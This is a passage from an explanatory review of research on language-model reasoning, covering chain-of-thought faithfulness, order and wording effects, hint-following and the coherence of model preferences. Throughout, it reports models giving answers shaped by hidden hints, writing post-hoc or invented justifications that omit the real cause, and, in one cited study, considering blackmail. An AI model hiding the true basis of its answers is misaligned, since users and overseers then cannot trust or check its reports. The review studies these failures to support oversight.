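| Raters | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.00 to +0.10 | −0.94 to −0.76 | −0.41 to −0.35 |
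| OpenAI models | +0.57 to +0.64 | −1.25 to −1.22 | −0.22 to −0.15 |
| Other models | +0.61 to +0.62 | −0.84 to −0.77 | −0.05 to −0.03 |

The models' average rating of the same answers differed by 1.4 to 1.9 points depending on which argument they read. When they read both arguments, the average stayed close to its initial value. A chain of thought that considers only harm is like reading only one argument, so asking a model to argue both sides before it decides might reduce the effect of where its reasoning starts.

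GPT-4o wrote these one-sided arguments on request, so the experiment does not show that models would write them unprompted. The raters may also have taken a one-sided argument as a hint about the answer the user wanted. Some of the changes in ratings were reasonable. For example, a bedroom is a less private place to listen if someone else sleeps there.

A model may respond differently to reasons it writes itself than to reasons written by others. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains of thought in which a model was considering blackmail. Sentences the researchers wrote to express doubts or ethical concerns had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail someone. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point in the chain had much larger effects.

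### Does the mix of reasons explain the change in verdict?

Macar and colleagues' study of hiring decisions came closest to testing the whole formula. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a résumé and asked whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. They kept the résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They used eight prompts on which the model gave mixed answers, and generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name.

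They then grouped the sentences by meaning and measured how much the chance of an interview changed immediately after each kind of sentence. For example, sentences that described the candidate as overqualified greatly lowered it. A given kind of sentence had similar effects in different chains. The formula requires this if what follows from each reason is to stay the same.

The name changed how often the model wrote each kind of sentence. Macar and colleagues compared the chains for Black women and white men, the two groups with the largest difference in decisions. On average, 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came through changes in which sentences appeared. The name therefore changed the decision mostly by changing the reasons the model wrote, rather than what it concluded from the same reasons.

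The 77.5% figure is uncertain. The result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, and the analysis may overstate the influence of some sentences. The researchers note that "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a rejection but has hardly any effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. If sentences like this count among the reasons, 77.5% is too high. The study also changed a name rather than a reasoning strategy, so repeating it with two strategies would be a more direct test.

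Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared two strategies in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and had them either reason before deciding or decide before giving reasons. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight based on outcomes and eight on duties or rights.

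Models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before deciding, even though they appealed less to outcomes. On a scale where 0 means always saving the single person and 1 means always saving the group, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.79 when they reasoned first. Outcome-based reasons made up about 62% of those written after the decision and 53% of those written before it, so a simple version of the formula would predict a fall in the score.

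One explanation is that the two broad categories, "utilitarian" and "deontological", group together reasons that can lead to different choices. Samway and colleagues classed "every life has equal value" as a duty-based reason, but models that used it more also tended to save the larger group more often. The two measures also cover different dilemmas, because the score leaves out those with groups of equal size, and the formula does not apply when a model decides before reasoning. The category of a rationale is therefore not enough to predict the verdict, and a researcher applying the formula has to measure which choice each specific reason leads to.

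### Preferences that people construct

People's choices can also depend on which considerations a question emphasizes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated preference reversals with gambles in the early 1970s. They explained the reversals by arguing that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked, so the method of asking affects the result.

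Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar effect of wording in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% chose saving 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option.

The resemblance to language models is limited. Someone who prices a gamble sees the same odds and prizes as someone who chooses between two gambles, and only the weight given to each changes. In the doctor's example, the two chains may mention entirely different considerations. Researchers can also restart a model from the same sentence hundreds of times and measure which answers each reason leads to, which is impossible with a person.

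Bigelow and colleagues suggest another difference, that people usually plan what they will say while language models decide as they write. Someone telling a story who says "hole" by mistake instead of "hotel" is unlikely to move the story to a hole, but a model might. This is speculation, and they note that a hidden chain of thought could give a model something like a plan. If they are right, constructed preferences should be more fragile in models than in people, because one unlucky word could change the preference a model constructs.

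### Two readings of a coherent disagreement

The doctor now has a coherent argument for warning the partner and another for keeping the secret. This could mean either that the model has no settled judgement or that the question has more than one defensible answer.

Both can be true, since the first is about the model and the second is about the question. An ethics committee might accept that either policy is defensible, choose one and apply it to every patient. If both answers are defensible, neither verdict need be a mistake, but that does not explain why the choice should depend on whether the chain began with "Okay" or "To". (A model might also hold several stable rankings and use a different one under each strategy.)

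Making the case more one-sided can help show where the disagreement comes from. Suppose the disease is deadly, the partner is in immediate danger and a warning would certainly prevent infection. If the two strategies gave different answers only because the original question was finely balanced, they should now agree. If they still disagree in cases where almost everyone gives the same answer, the problem is more likely to be in the model.

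*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) collected data of this kind, but varied the order of the options rather than the reasoning strategy. Two Gemma models judged which argument was better in 15,000 pairs of short arguments, with each pair shown in both orders. Human ratings of the arguments indicated how close each comparison was.

| Judge | Preference flipped, people nearly tied | Preference flipped, people strongly agreed |
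|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 35.1% | 22.7% |

The larger model flipped mostly on close comparisons, which is consistent with the disagreement coming from the question itself. The smaller model also flipped on more than a fifth of the pairs where people had a clear preference, so close questions do not explain all of its flips. Some of the flips may be random variation between runs, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7. Close human ratings also do not prove that both answers are defensible, since people can be split because some of them are mistaken.

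Another test is to change something that should not affect the answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a report that the reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode. On the trolley problem, the difference disappeared when Himmelreich replaced "Should I...?" with "Is it morally permissible...?". The first wording had triggered safety refusals in GPT-4o, which made it look less utilitarian, so the difference was not a moral disagreement. The two wordings are not quite equivalent, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. On the footbridge problem, reasoning models still tended to give more utilitarian answers across different wordings, though they often refused or gave other answers, so that difference may partly be a moral disagreement.

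Passing such a test is weaker evidence of generally settled judgement if developers have trained the model to pass it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model to write arguments that it would itself judge good. Afterwards, reversing the options in difficult moral dilemmas changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it remained about as likely to side with whoever was telling the story in a dispute. When it compared pairs of arguments, reversing their order changed its verdict in 38.5% of cases, up from about 30%.

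The doctor could also fix the premise by telling the model, under both strategies, that confidentiality takes priority over preventing harm. In the invented example, this should make nearly all the chains rights-based and bring the probability of A close to 10% under both prompts. If it does, the original disagreement probably came from the choice between harm and rights, on which reasonable people differ. If one prompt still leads to A 40% of the time, that choice cannot be the whole explanation. The model may be failing to follow the instruction, or it may interpret what confidentiality requires inconsistently.

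## Does the written reasoning account for the choice?

Suppose the doctor's model gives the intensive-care bed to patient B and writes that B has the better chance of survival. The argument is coherent, and B does have the better chance. But B is also younger and was the second patient the doctor described. A model that always favoured younger patients, or the second patient described, would also pick B and could write the same argument.

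A reader can't tell from one verdict which of these rules produced it. The model's written argument helps little, because language models can write plausible reasons for almost any conclusion, as GPT-4o did in Palta and colleagues' experiment. It is more informative to ask a second question on which the rules lead to different verdicts, such as the same case with the patients' ages swapped.

### Opposite questions, same answer

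Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of plain factual questions about places, films, books and people. The questions in each pair differ only in the order of the things compared, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" If the answer to one is yes, the answer to the other must be no. Many earlier studies had instead put a misleading hint in the prompt or edited the chain of thought.

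In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In many of those 126 runs, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who read only one chain of reasoning might accept its standard, but no single standard produces both answers.

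If a model says yes to each question in such a pair exactly when it judges the first thing to be larger, its two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. This holds even if it doesn't know the sizes and guesses new ones on every run, as long as its guesses don't depend on the order of the question. The two rates of "no" should also add up to 100%, but Gemini's were 99% and 63%, a total of 162%.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 4,834 pairs to models from six developers and sampled ten chains for each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

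- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, so that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all the questions of that type, such as those about which of two books is shorter.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
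|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
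| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also depend on the choice of questions. Earlier versions of the study reported 3.2 to 19.6%, and the rates fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

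One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and still judged 2% of them ambiguous, which is higher than the unfaithfulness rate of nine of the sixteen entries in the table. In one pair that counted against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model said that each of two cities was smaller than the other, but Spanish Wikipedia gives the area of one of them as 27 square kilometres and English Wikipedia gives it as 59. Ambiguity might therefore explain many of the cases at the bottom of the table, but it can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13%.

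The test is lenient in other ways. It would not count a model that said yes to one question every time and to its reverse 40% of the time, although those rates add up to 140%. It also checks for only one hidden influence, a lean towards yes or no. A rate of 0.04% therefore does not mean that 99.96% of the model's chains are faithful.

Claude's very low rate with a small reasoning allowance is also partly due to its not always giving a clear answer. With up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, at least one of ten attempts gave no clear answer on 27% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose from 2 to about 12. Arcuschin and colleagues examined these cases and found that, in the longer chains, Claude sometimes made up reasons for an answer where it had declined to give one in the shorter chains.

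### Did the answer come before the reasons?

The wording of a question might change which facts the model produces, and the answer might then follow from those facts. A contradictory pair therefore doesn't prove that the answer was fixed before the reasoning was written.

In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. In all 25 runs of one question, it answered that *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 runs of the reverse, it answered that *Puratchikkaaran* did. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated the other film before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second. When the researchers asked directly for that film's date, with reasoning on, the answers ranged from 1987 to 2013. The model could not recall the date, and the dates it made up depended on the order of the question.

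This could have happened in two ways. The model may have leaned towards yes from the start and invented a date to fit, which would be post-hoc rationalisation. Or the words "released later" may have made the model more likely to write a later date, and the answer then followed from that date. In the second case the chain did produce the answer, as it mostly seemed to in Macar and colleagues' hiring study. Either way, the chain leaves out the influence of the wording.

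Arcuschin and colleagues favour rationalisation but call their evidence preliminary. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median model had 18% of pairs in which the argument changed but the facts did not, so differences in recall cannot explain those cases. They also trained a probe on Llama 3.3. A probe is a small program that makes predictions from a network's activations, the numbers inside it. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could predict how strongly the model would lean towards yes on a type of question, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation between types. This shows that the lean was present early, but not that it determined the answers.

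A chain of reasoning can also fail to support a correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning mode off, had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found they did not work, and claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n above 1. The final answer, n = 1, was right, but the model had not proved it. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the deduction invalid.

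### Opposite answers, similar reasoning

Researchers can also take cases where a model changed its verdict and check how much its reasoning changed too. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models on factual questions, each accompanied by a document that gave a wrong answer. In one version, the model answered first, and then the user said they had found a source that contradicted the answer. In another, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

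The models gave opposite answers under these two prompts in 71 cases. To compare the reasoning chains, Jeripity Venkata used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how closely two lists match. Chains that led to opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for chains that led to the same answer and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions.

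Only GPT-4o's chains were clearly less similar when its answers differed, by an average of 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.188). Its chains contained specific facts under the first prompt and admissions of ignorance under the second. This result comes from only 12 pairs. The other models, with 3 to 13 pairs each, showed no statistically reliable difference, but samples this small could easily miss one.

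The 96% figure is weaker evidence about the reasons than it seems. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the document called him a politician. Both of Claude's reasoning chains mentioned his astronomy, the comet he co-discovered and his guitar teaching, and they scored 0.916 for similarity. But the chain that agreed with the document added that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician. That sentence gives a reason for the different answer but hardly affects a score based on the whole text.

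The comparison also removed some of the relevant reasons. Jeripity Venkata deleted phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before measuring similarity, to keep superficial wording from affecting the result. But the two prompts differed in how far the model should trust the document, so a model could reasonably state the same facts under both prompts and follow the document under only one. The study therefore shows that the facts in a chain of reasoning poorly predict its answer, but it does not show that the reasoning played no part.

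A model's stated confidence is a weak substitute for checking its argument, though Jeripity Venkata suggests that readers pay attention to confidence instead. On obscure questions, confidence was higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Claude, confidence across all the prompts had almost no relation to whether it followed the document.

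### What activations reveal before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, its activations might reveal this in advance. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three small open models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward one option, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and set aside chains of thought that mentioned the hint. Switches to other options were uncommon, so random variation probably explains few of the motivated cases.

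A probe that read the activations just before the first word of the chain of thought could partly predict which responses would be motivated. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random motivated response above a random response of another kind, was between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then considered only the responses that chose the hinted option, and tried to identify which would have been different without the hint. A probe that read the model's activations before the chain began did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain. A probe that read the activations at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for the Llama model. The written reasoning was therefore of limited help in spotting the hint's influence, at least for GPT-5 nano. That is a small model, and a stronger one might notice more.

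Being able to predict an answer does not show that the model has already chosen it. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint on a question it finds hard, so the probe may be detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they do not know which features their probes use or whether those features affect the answer.

Another of their results complicates the idea of an early decision. On one set of questions, a probe could identify the hinted option from the Qwen model's activations with 99% accuracy at the start of the chain. Accuracy fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, some of the hint's influence may come after the model has written most of its reasoning.

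A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports this test on one reasoning model. Probes predicted the model's answer with some success, but altering the activations rarely changed that answer. The intervention may have been too weak, or the probes may have detected something related to the answer, such as how plausible a statement is, rather than a stored decision.

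The same study points out that reasoning after the fact can be efficient. If a model is already confident of the answer, working it out again wastes computation. The reasons it then writes may be good even though they did not determine the answer.

### Two simpler tests

Without access to activations, one can compare the answers a model gives with and without a chain of thought, but matching answers don't show that the chain played no part in the choice. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same when the model strongly favoured one option from the start, but that unfaithful chains were more common when its initial preference was weak. We therefore can't infer whether the reasoning was faithful from a low flip rate between reasoning modes, like the 1% that Madur measured for Claude.

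A researcher can also edit the chain and see whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a problem with this method. A small Qwen model answered 82% of 150 commonsense questions correctly when given a sound chain. When the chain ended with a wrong answer instead, the model gave that answer 76% of the time. The model may have simply copied the last answer it saw, so this result doesn't prove that it relies on its reasoning. A better test would remove the stated answer before changing the steps.

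### What the final answer leaves out

Users of reasoning models often see only the final reply, which may contain a new and shorter explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared this reply with the preceding chain of thought in 12 open reasoning models. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched both the chain of thought and the reply for words related to the hint.

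| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and reply | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with such words only in the chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, whose replies never contained them.

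Much of this range probably reflects how much the models write in their replies. Many replies from the models with the highest rates were a single letter. A reply of "C" doesn't mention the hint, but it gives the user no reason at all rather than a false one. Output limits also cut off 27% of the Step-3.5-Flash responses, which may have removed some mentions of the hint.

The word search is also imprecise, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in a long chain without referring to the hint, and the search misses paraphrases. Young also counted every response that matched the hinted wrong answer, without checking whether the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. The 55.4% figure is therefore a rough guide to what replies omit, but it does not measure how often models hide the reason for an answer.

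Some of the longer replies are more troubling. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its chain that the medical evidence supported option B, but chose option D, which the hint suggested. Its reply then justified D with an argument about diluted urine that did not appear in the chain. A user who saw only the reply would have read a coherent medical explanation with no sign that the model had chosen D for another reason.

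Jeripity Venkata's study also suggests that a model's internal reasoning can be more revealing than the reasoning it shows the user. When reasoning models changed their answers, their internal reasoning changed more (similarity 0.709) than the reasoning they showed (0.787). The difference came mainly from 13 Gemini pairs, and Claude showed no such gap.

### When a nudge becomes part of the argument

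Access to the full chain of thought may help less with moral questions. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to a nudge, a note claiming that experts or most people favour one option. They examined 500 chains of thought from cases where a model first answered correctly but switched after a misleading nudge, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them by what had gone wrong.

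| Type of question | The nudge affected the reasoning | The reasoning was right but the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 81.6% | 16.0% |
| Factual | 62.8% | 34.8% |

In one factual example, the model wrote that turning up the volume changes a sound's amplitude and not its frequency, and that option B was therefore wrong, but it then answered B. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the reasoning pointed to option B but the answer was D.

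The influence of a nudge was harder to spot in a moral example. After a nudge about what most people thought, a model argued that staying up late to help one's boss is commonly accepted and therefore morally acceptable. The argument used the view's popularity as a premise. A reader who did not know about the nudge might disagree with that premise, but would have no reason to suspect that it came from the nudge.

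When the models reasoned before answering moral questions, strong misleading nudges overturned 51% of their correct answers, up from 37% without reasoning first. Helpful nudges also corrected wrong answers more often, by almost the same amount, so the models were easier to influence in both directions. The reasoning was only one or two sentences long, but when GPT-4o could reason at length, it gave in even more often to moral nudges that cited experts.

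The contrast between moral and factual questions is less certain than it appears in the table. Without a nudge, the models matched the answer key on 69.1% of factual questions but only 50.3% of moral ones, which is no better than guessing between two options, so many of their initially "correct" moral answers were probably lucky. If a model's ordinary reasoning rarely leads to the answer in the key, its chains will rarely contain that answer, whatever effect the nudge has. The nudge also affected the reasoning in most factual cases, so this problem is not limited to moral questions.

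### What a reader can infer from coherence

A coherent chain of thought is less informative than an incoherent one about whether a model followed its stated rule. In an invented example, half of a model's verdicts follow the rule stated in its reasoning, and the model writes a coherent chain for 98% of those verdicts and 90% of the others. A coherent chain then raises the probability that the model followed its rule from 50% to only 52%, while an incoherent one lowers it to 17%. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

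The doctor can still use a coherent chain of reasoning as an argument. She can check the survival figures, see whether the conclusion follows and look for considerations the model left out. If the argument holds up, it is a good reason to give B the bed, whatever caused the model to write it. But she can't infer that the model would apply the same reasoning to the next two patients, which matters if the hospital plans to use the model for many decisions.

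To test that, she could ask "Should A get the bed instead of B?" and "Should B get the bed instead of A?" twenty times each. If the model said yes to the first question 70% of the time and to the second 80%, its answers would depend partly on the wording, however good each argument was. Two "no" answers would be harder to interpret, since the model might consider the patients' claims equal. She should therefore offer a tie as a third option.

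A model that always favoured the younger patient would pass this test even if it wrote only about survival, so she would also need to swap the patients' ages. Each pair of questions can reveal only the influence it was designed to test, so she would have to guess which influences the reasoning might have left out.

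## Do a model's choices fit one set of preferences?

Swapping two patients' ages tests a single comparison. If a hospital plans to use a model for many decisions, the model's choices also need to be consistent with one another, so that one ranking or one scale of value could have produced them all.

### Rankings, utilities and chance

Suppose the doctor has three treatments for a patient, X, Y and Z, and asks the model to compare them two at a time. If the model prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it should also prefer X to Z, a requirement called transitivity. If the model's choices are transitive, the doctor can give each treatment a number, its utility, so that the preferred treatment in each pair has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 7 and 0.

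If the model prefers Z to X instead, no numbers will work, because X's would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. Someone with circular preferences like these, who would pay a dollar for each swap to a preferred object, could make three swaps and end up with the original object and three dollars less.

A test with three options is easy to pass by chance. Choices between the three pairs can form eight patterns, six of which fit a ranking, so a model choosing at random would pass three times in four. With seven options, there are 21 pairs and about 2.1 million patterns, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, fit a ranking.

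Since a model may answer differently on different runs, researchers measure how often it makes each choice. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the model chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it also chooses X over Z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, it chooses X over Z at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two rates.

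The strong condition follows from a simple random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility. For every comparison, the model adds independent random noise to both utilities and chooses the option with the higher total. In Bradley–Terry, a common version, the probability of choosing X over Y is 1/(1 + e^(u_Y − u_X)), where u_X and u_Y are their utilities. If the utilities of X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0, X beats Y 73% of the time, Y beats Z 73% of the time and X beats Z 88% of the time.

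A more general random utility model lets the whole ranking change from one choice to the next. Suppose a language model uses the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY a third of the time each. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time. The overall preferences form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785.

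Even a mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. If X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, at least 80% of the rankings must have X above Y and Y above Z. All of these have X above Z, so X must beat Z at least 80% of the time. In general, the rate for X over Z must be at least the sum of the other two rates minus 1.

These invented rates show how the conditions differ:

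| X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | yes | yes | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | yes | no | no |
| 100% | 55% | 56% | yes | no | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | no | no | yes |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | yes | no | no |

The third row could arise if X and Y were the same drug but Y had one extra side effect, while Z was an operation. X is plainly better than Y, so the model always chooses X over Y. Both drugs are hard to compare with the operation, so the model chooses each of them over it only slightly more than half the time. The ranking is X, Y, Z, yet the rates fail the strong condition. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't prove that a model has more than one ranking.

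### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of statements describing outcomes of many kinds, and fitted a fixed utility plus noise to each outcome. As *Incoherent Values?* summarises their results, the models' choices were stable and transitive, one utility function could represent them, and larger, more capable models were more coherent. On this view, models acquire something like values of their own as they grow. (Whether such values guide what a model does elsewhere is a separate question.)

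*Incoherent Values?* objects that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, and tests whether the preferences extend to new cases. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn each outcome they took from the earlier study into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. An invented example might run from a patient who regains consciousness to one who goes home fully recovered. They used GPT-5.5 to check the order of the steps, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

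They then compared each of the seven versions with the same unrelated statement, 20 times each, with the two options in both orders. If a model prefers the original outcome to that statement, it should also prefer a better version of the outcome. The share of trials in which it chooses each version should therefore never fall as the versions improve. For example, choosing the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth only 45% counts as a fall. With 30 comparison statements for each ladder, there are 3,000 sequences per model. The score, called strict monotonicity, is the percentage of sequences with no falls.

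Six models ran both with and without reasoning. The last two columns show the share of sequences with a statistically significant trend across the seven versions.

| Model | No fall, reasoning off | No fall, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
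| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning on scored higher than the largest with reasoning off, and the middle-sized model scored highest in both modes. The researchers suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small models' preferences more coherent, but they did not test this.

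Reasoning helped Claude and Nemotron much less, and GLM did worse with reasoning on. The large effect may therefore be specific to the GPT-5.4 models, and part of it may come from the different prompt used with reasoning.

The score also has the weakness of counting flat sequences as passes. A model that always chose the comparison statement, regardless of the ladder, would score 100%. Flat sequences can be reasonable, since some statements may be better than anything on a given ladder, but they provide little evidence about coherence. They are also common. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Claude's sequences had no fall but only 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% were flat or nearly flat.

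For all six models, reasoning reduced the share of sequences with a significant trend. This suggests that some of the improvement in the GPT-5.4 scores came from more decisive choices, which produce more flat sequences, rather than from a better sense of how the versions compare. Counting only the sequences that rise would help separate the two effects.

The falls are still a problem because the models chose the better version 91 to 99% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. A model has circular preferences if it prefers the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to some other statement, and that statement to the fifth. Most falls were small, however. A curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in a typical sequence, and position on the ladder helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

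Coherence also depended on the subject. With reasoning off, the average score was 68% for outcomes about life and species, but only 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. With reasoning on, the score for life and species rose to 89%, while personal freedom and religion barely changed, at 39% and 43%. These averages cover slightly different sets of models. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. If so, reasoning may help least on contested questions, which are where a hospital would most want a settled policy.

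Neither study settles how scale affects the consistency of a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one utility function fits a given set of choices, and a larger model could do better on that test without extending its preferences any better to new cases. The GPT-5.4 models probably differ in training as well as size.

### One noisy ranking or several?

If a model's choices don't fit one ranking, its inconsistencies may be random errors, or it may be using different rankings at different times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. Each model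 compared every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings.

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In the table's second row, for example, X should beat Z at least 90% of the time but does so only 60% of the time, a shortfall of 30 points. Even a model with fixed utilities would show some shortfall by chance in a limited number of trials, so the researchers simulated such models, without assuming a particular shape for the noise, and compared the average shortfalls.

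The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. They remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so a mixture of prompts can't fully explain them. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

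A circle like this violates even the weak condition. Many of the other violations could be milder, like the one in the example of the drug with an extra side effect. The people in the car dilemmas differ in features such as age, sex and occupation, so some pairs are much easier to compare than others. The simulated models, which use independent noise, don't account for this.

To test their own explanation, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, the mixture picks ranking k with probability π_k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's utilities. The coin toss allows for cases where a model declines to judge and picks at random. The probability of choosing i over j is therefore

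Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + e^(u_jk − u_ik))].

The effective number of rankings summarises each result. It is 2 if two rankings have equal weight and about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%. In the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.6 for human answers, which came from many different people. The main human ranking, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the main human ranking.

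If it takes more than one ranking to describe a model's choices, the model does not necessarily have more than one set of values. It also took about three rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1's choices about the populations of American cities. Two of them placed Denver third and the main one placed it 41st, when it is 19th. Population is a question of fact, so a difference in values can't explain the disagreement, which seems to reflect the model's uncertainty about Denver in particular.

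The mixture usually predicted choices between held-back pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains in the car dilemmas and the half-lives. This is good evidence that one ranking doesn't fully describe the choices, but weaker evidence that the models have a few distinct points of view. DeepSeek's 4.9 is almost the maximum the method allows, and in tests on artificial data the method became less reliable with five rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit needed only one ranking, yet the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain those violations, and it could contribute to the other violations too.

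### Ranking moral wrongs

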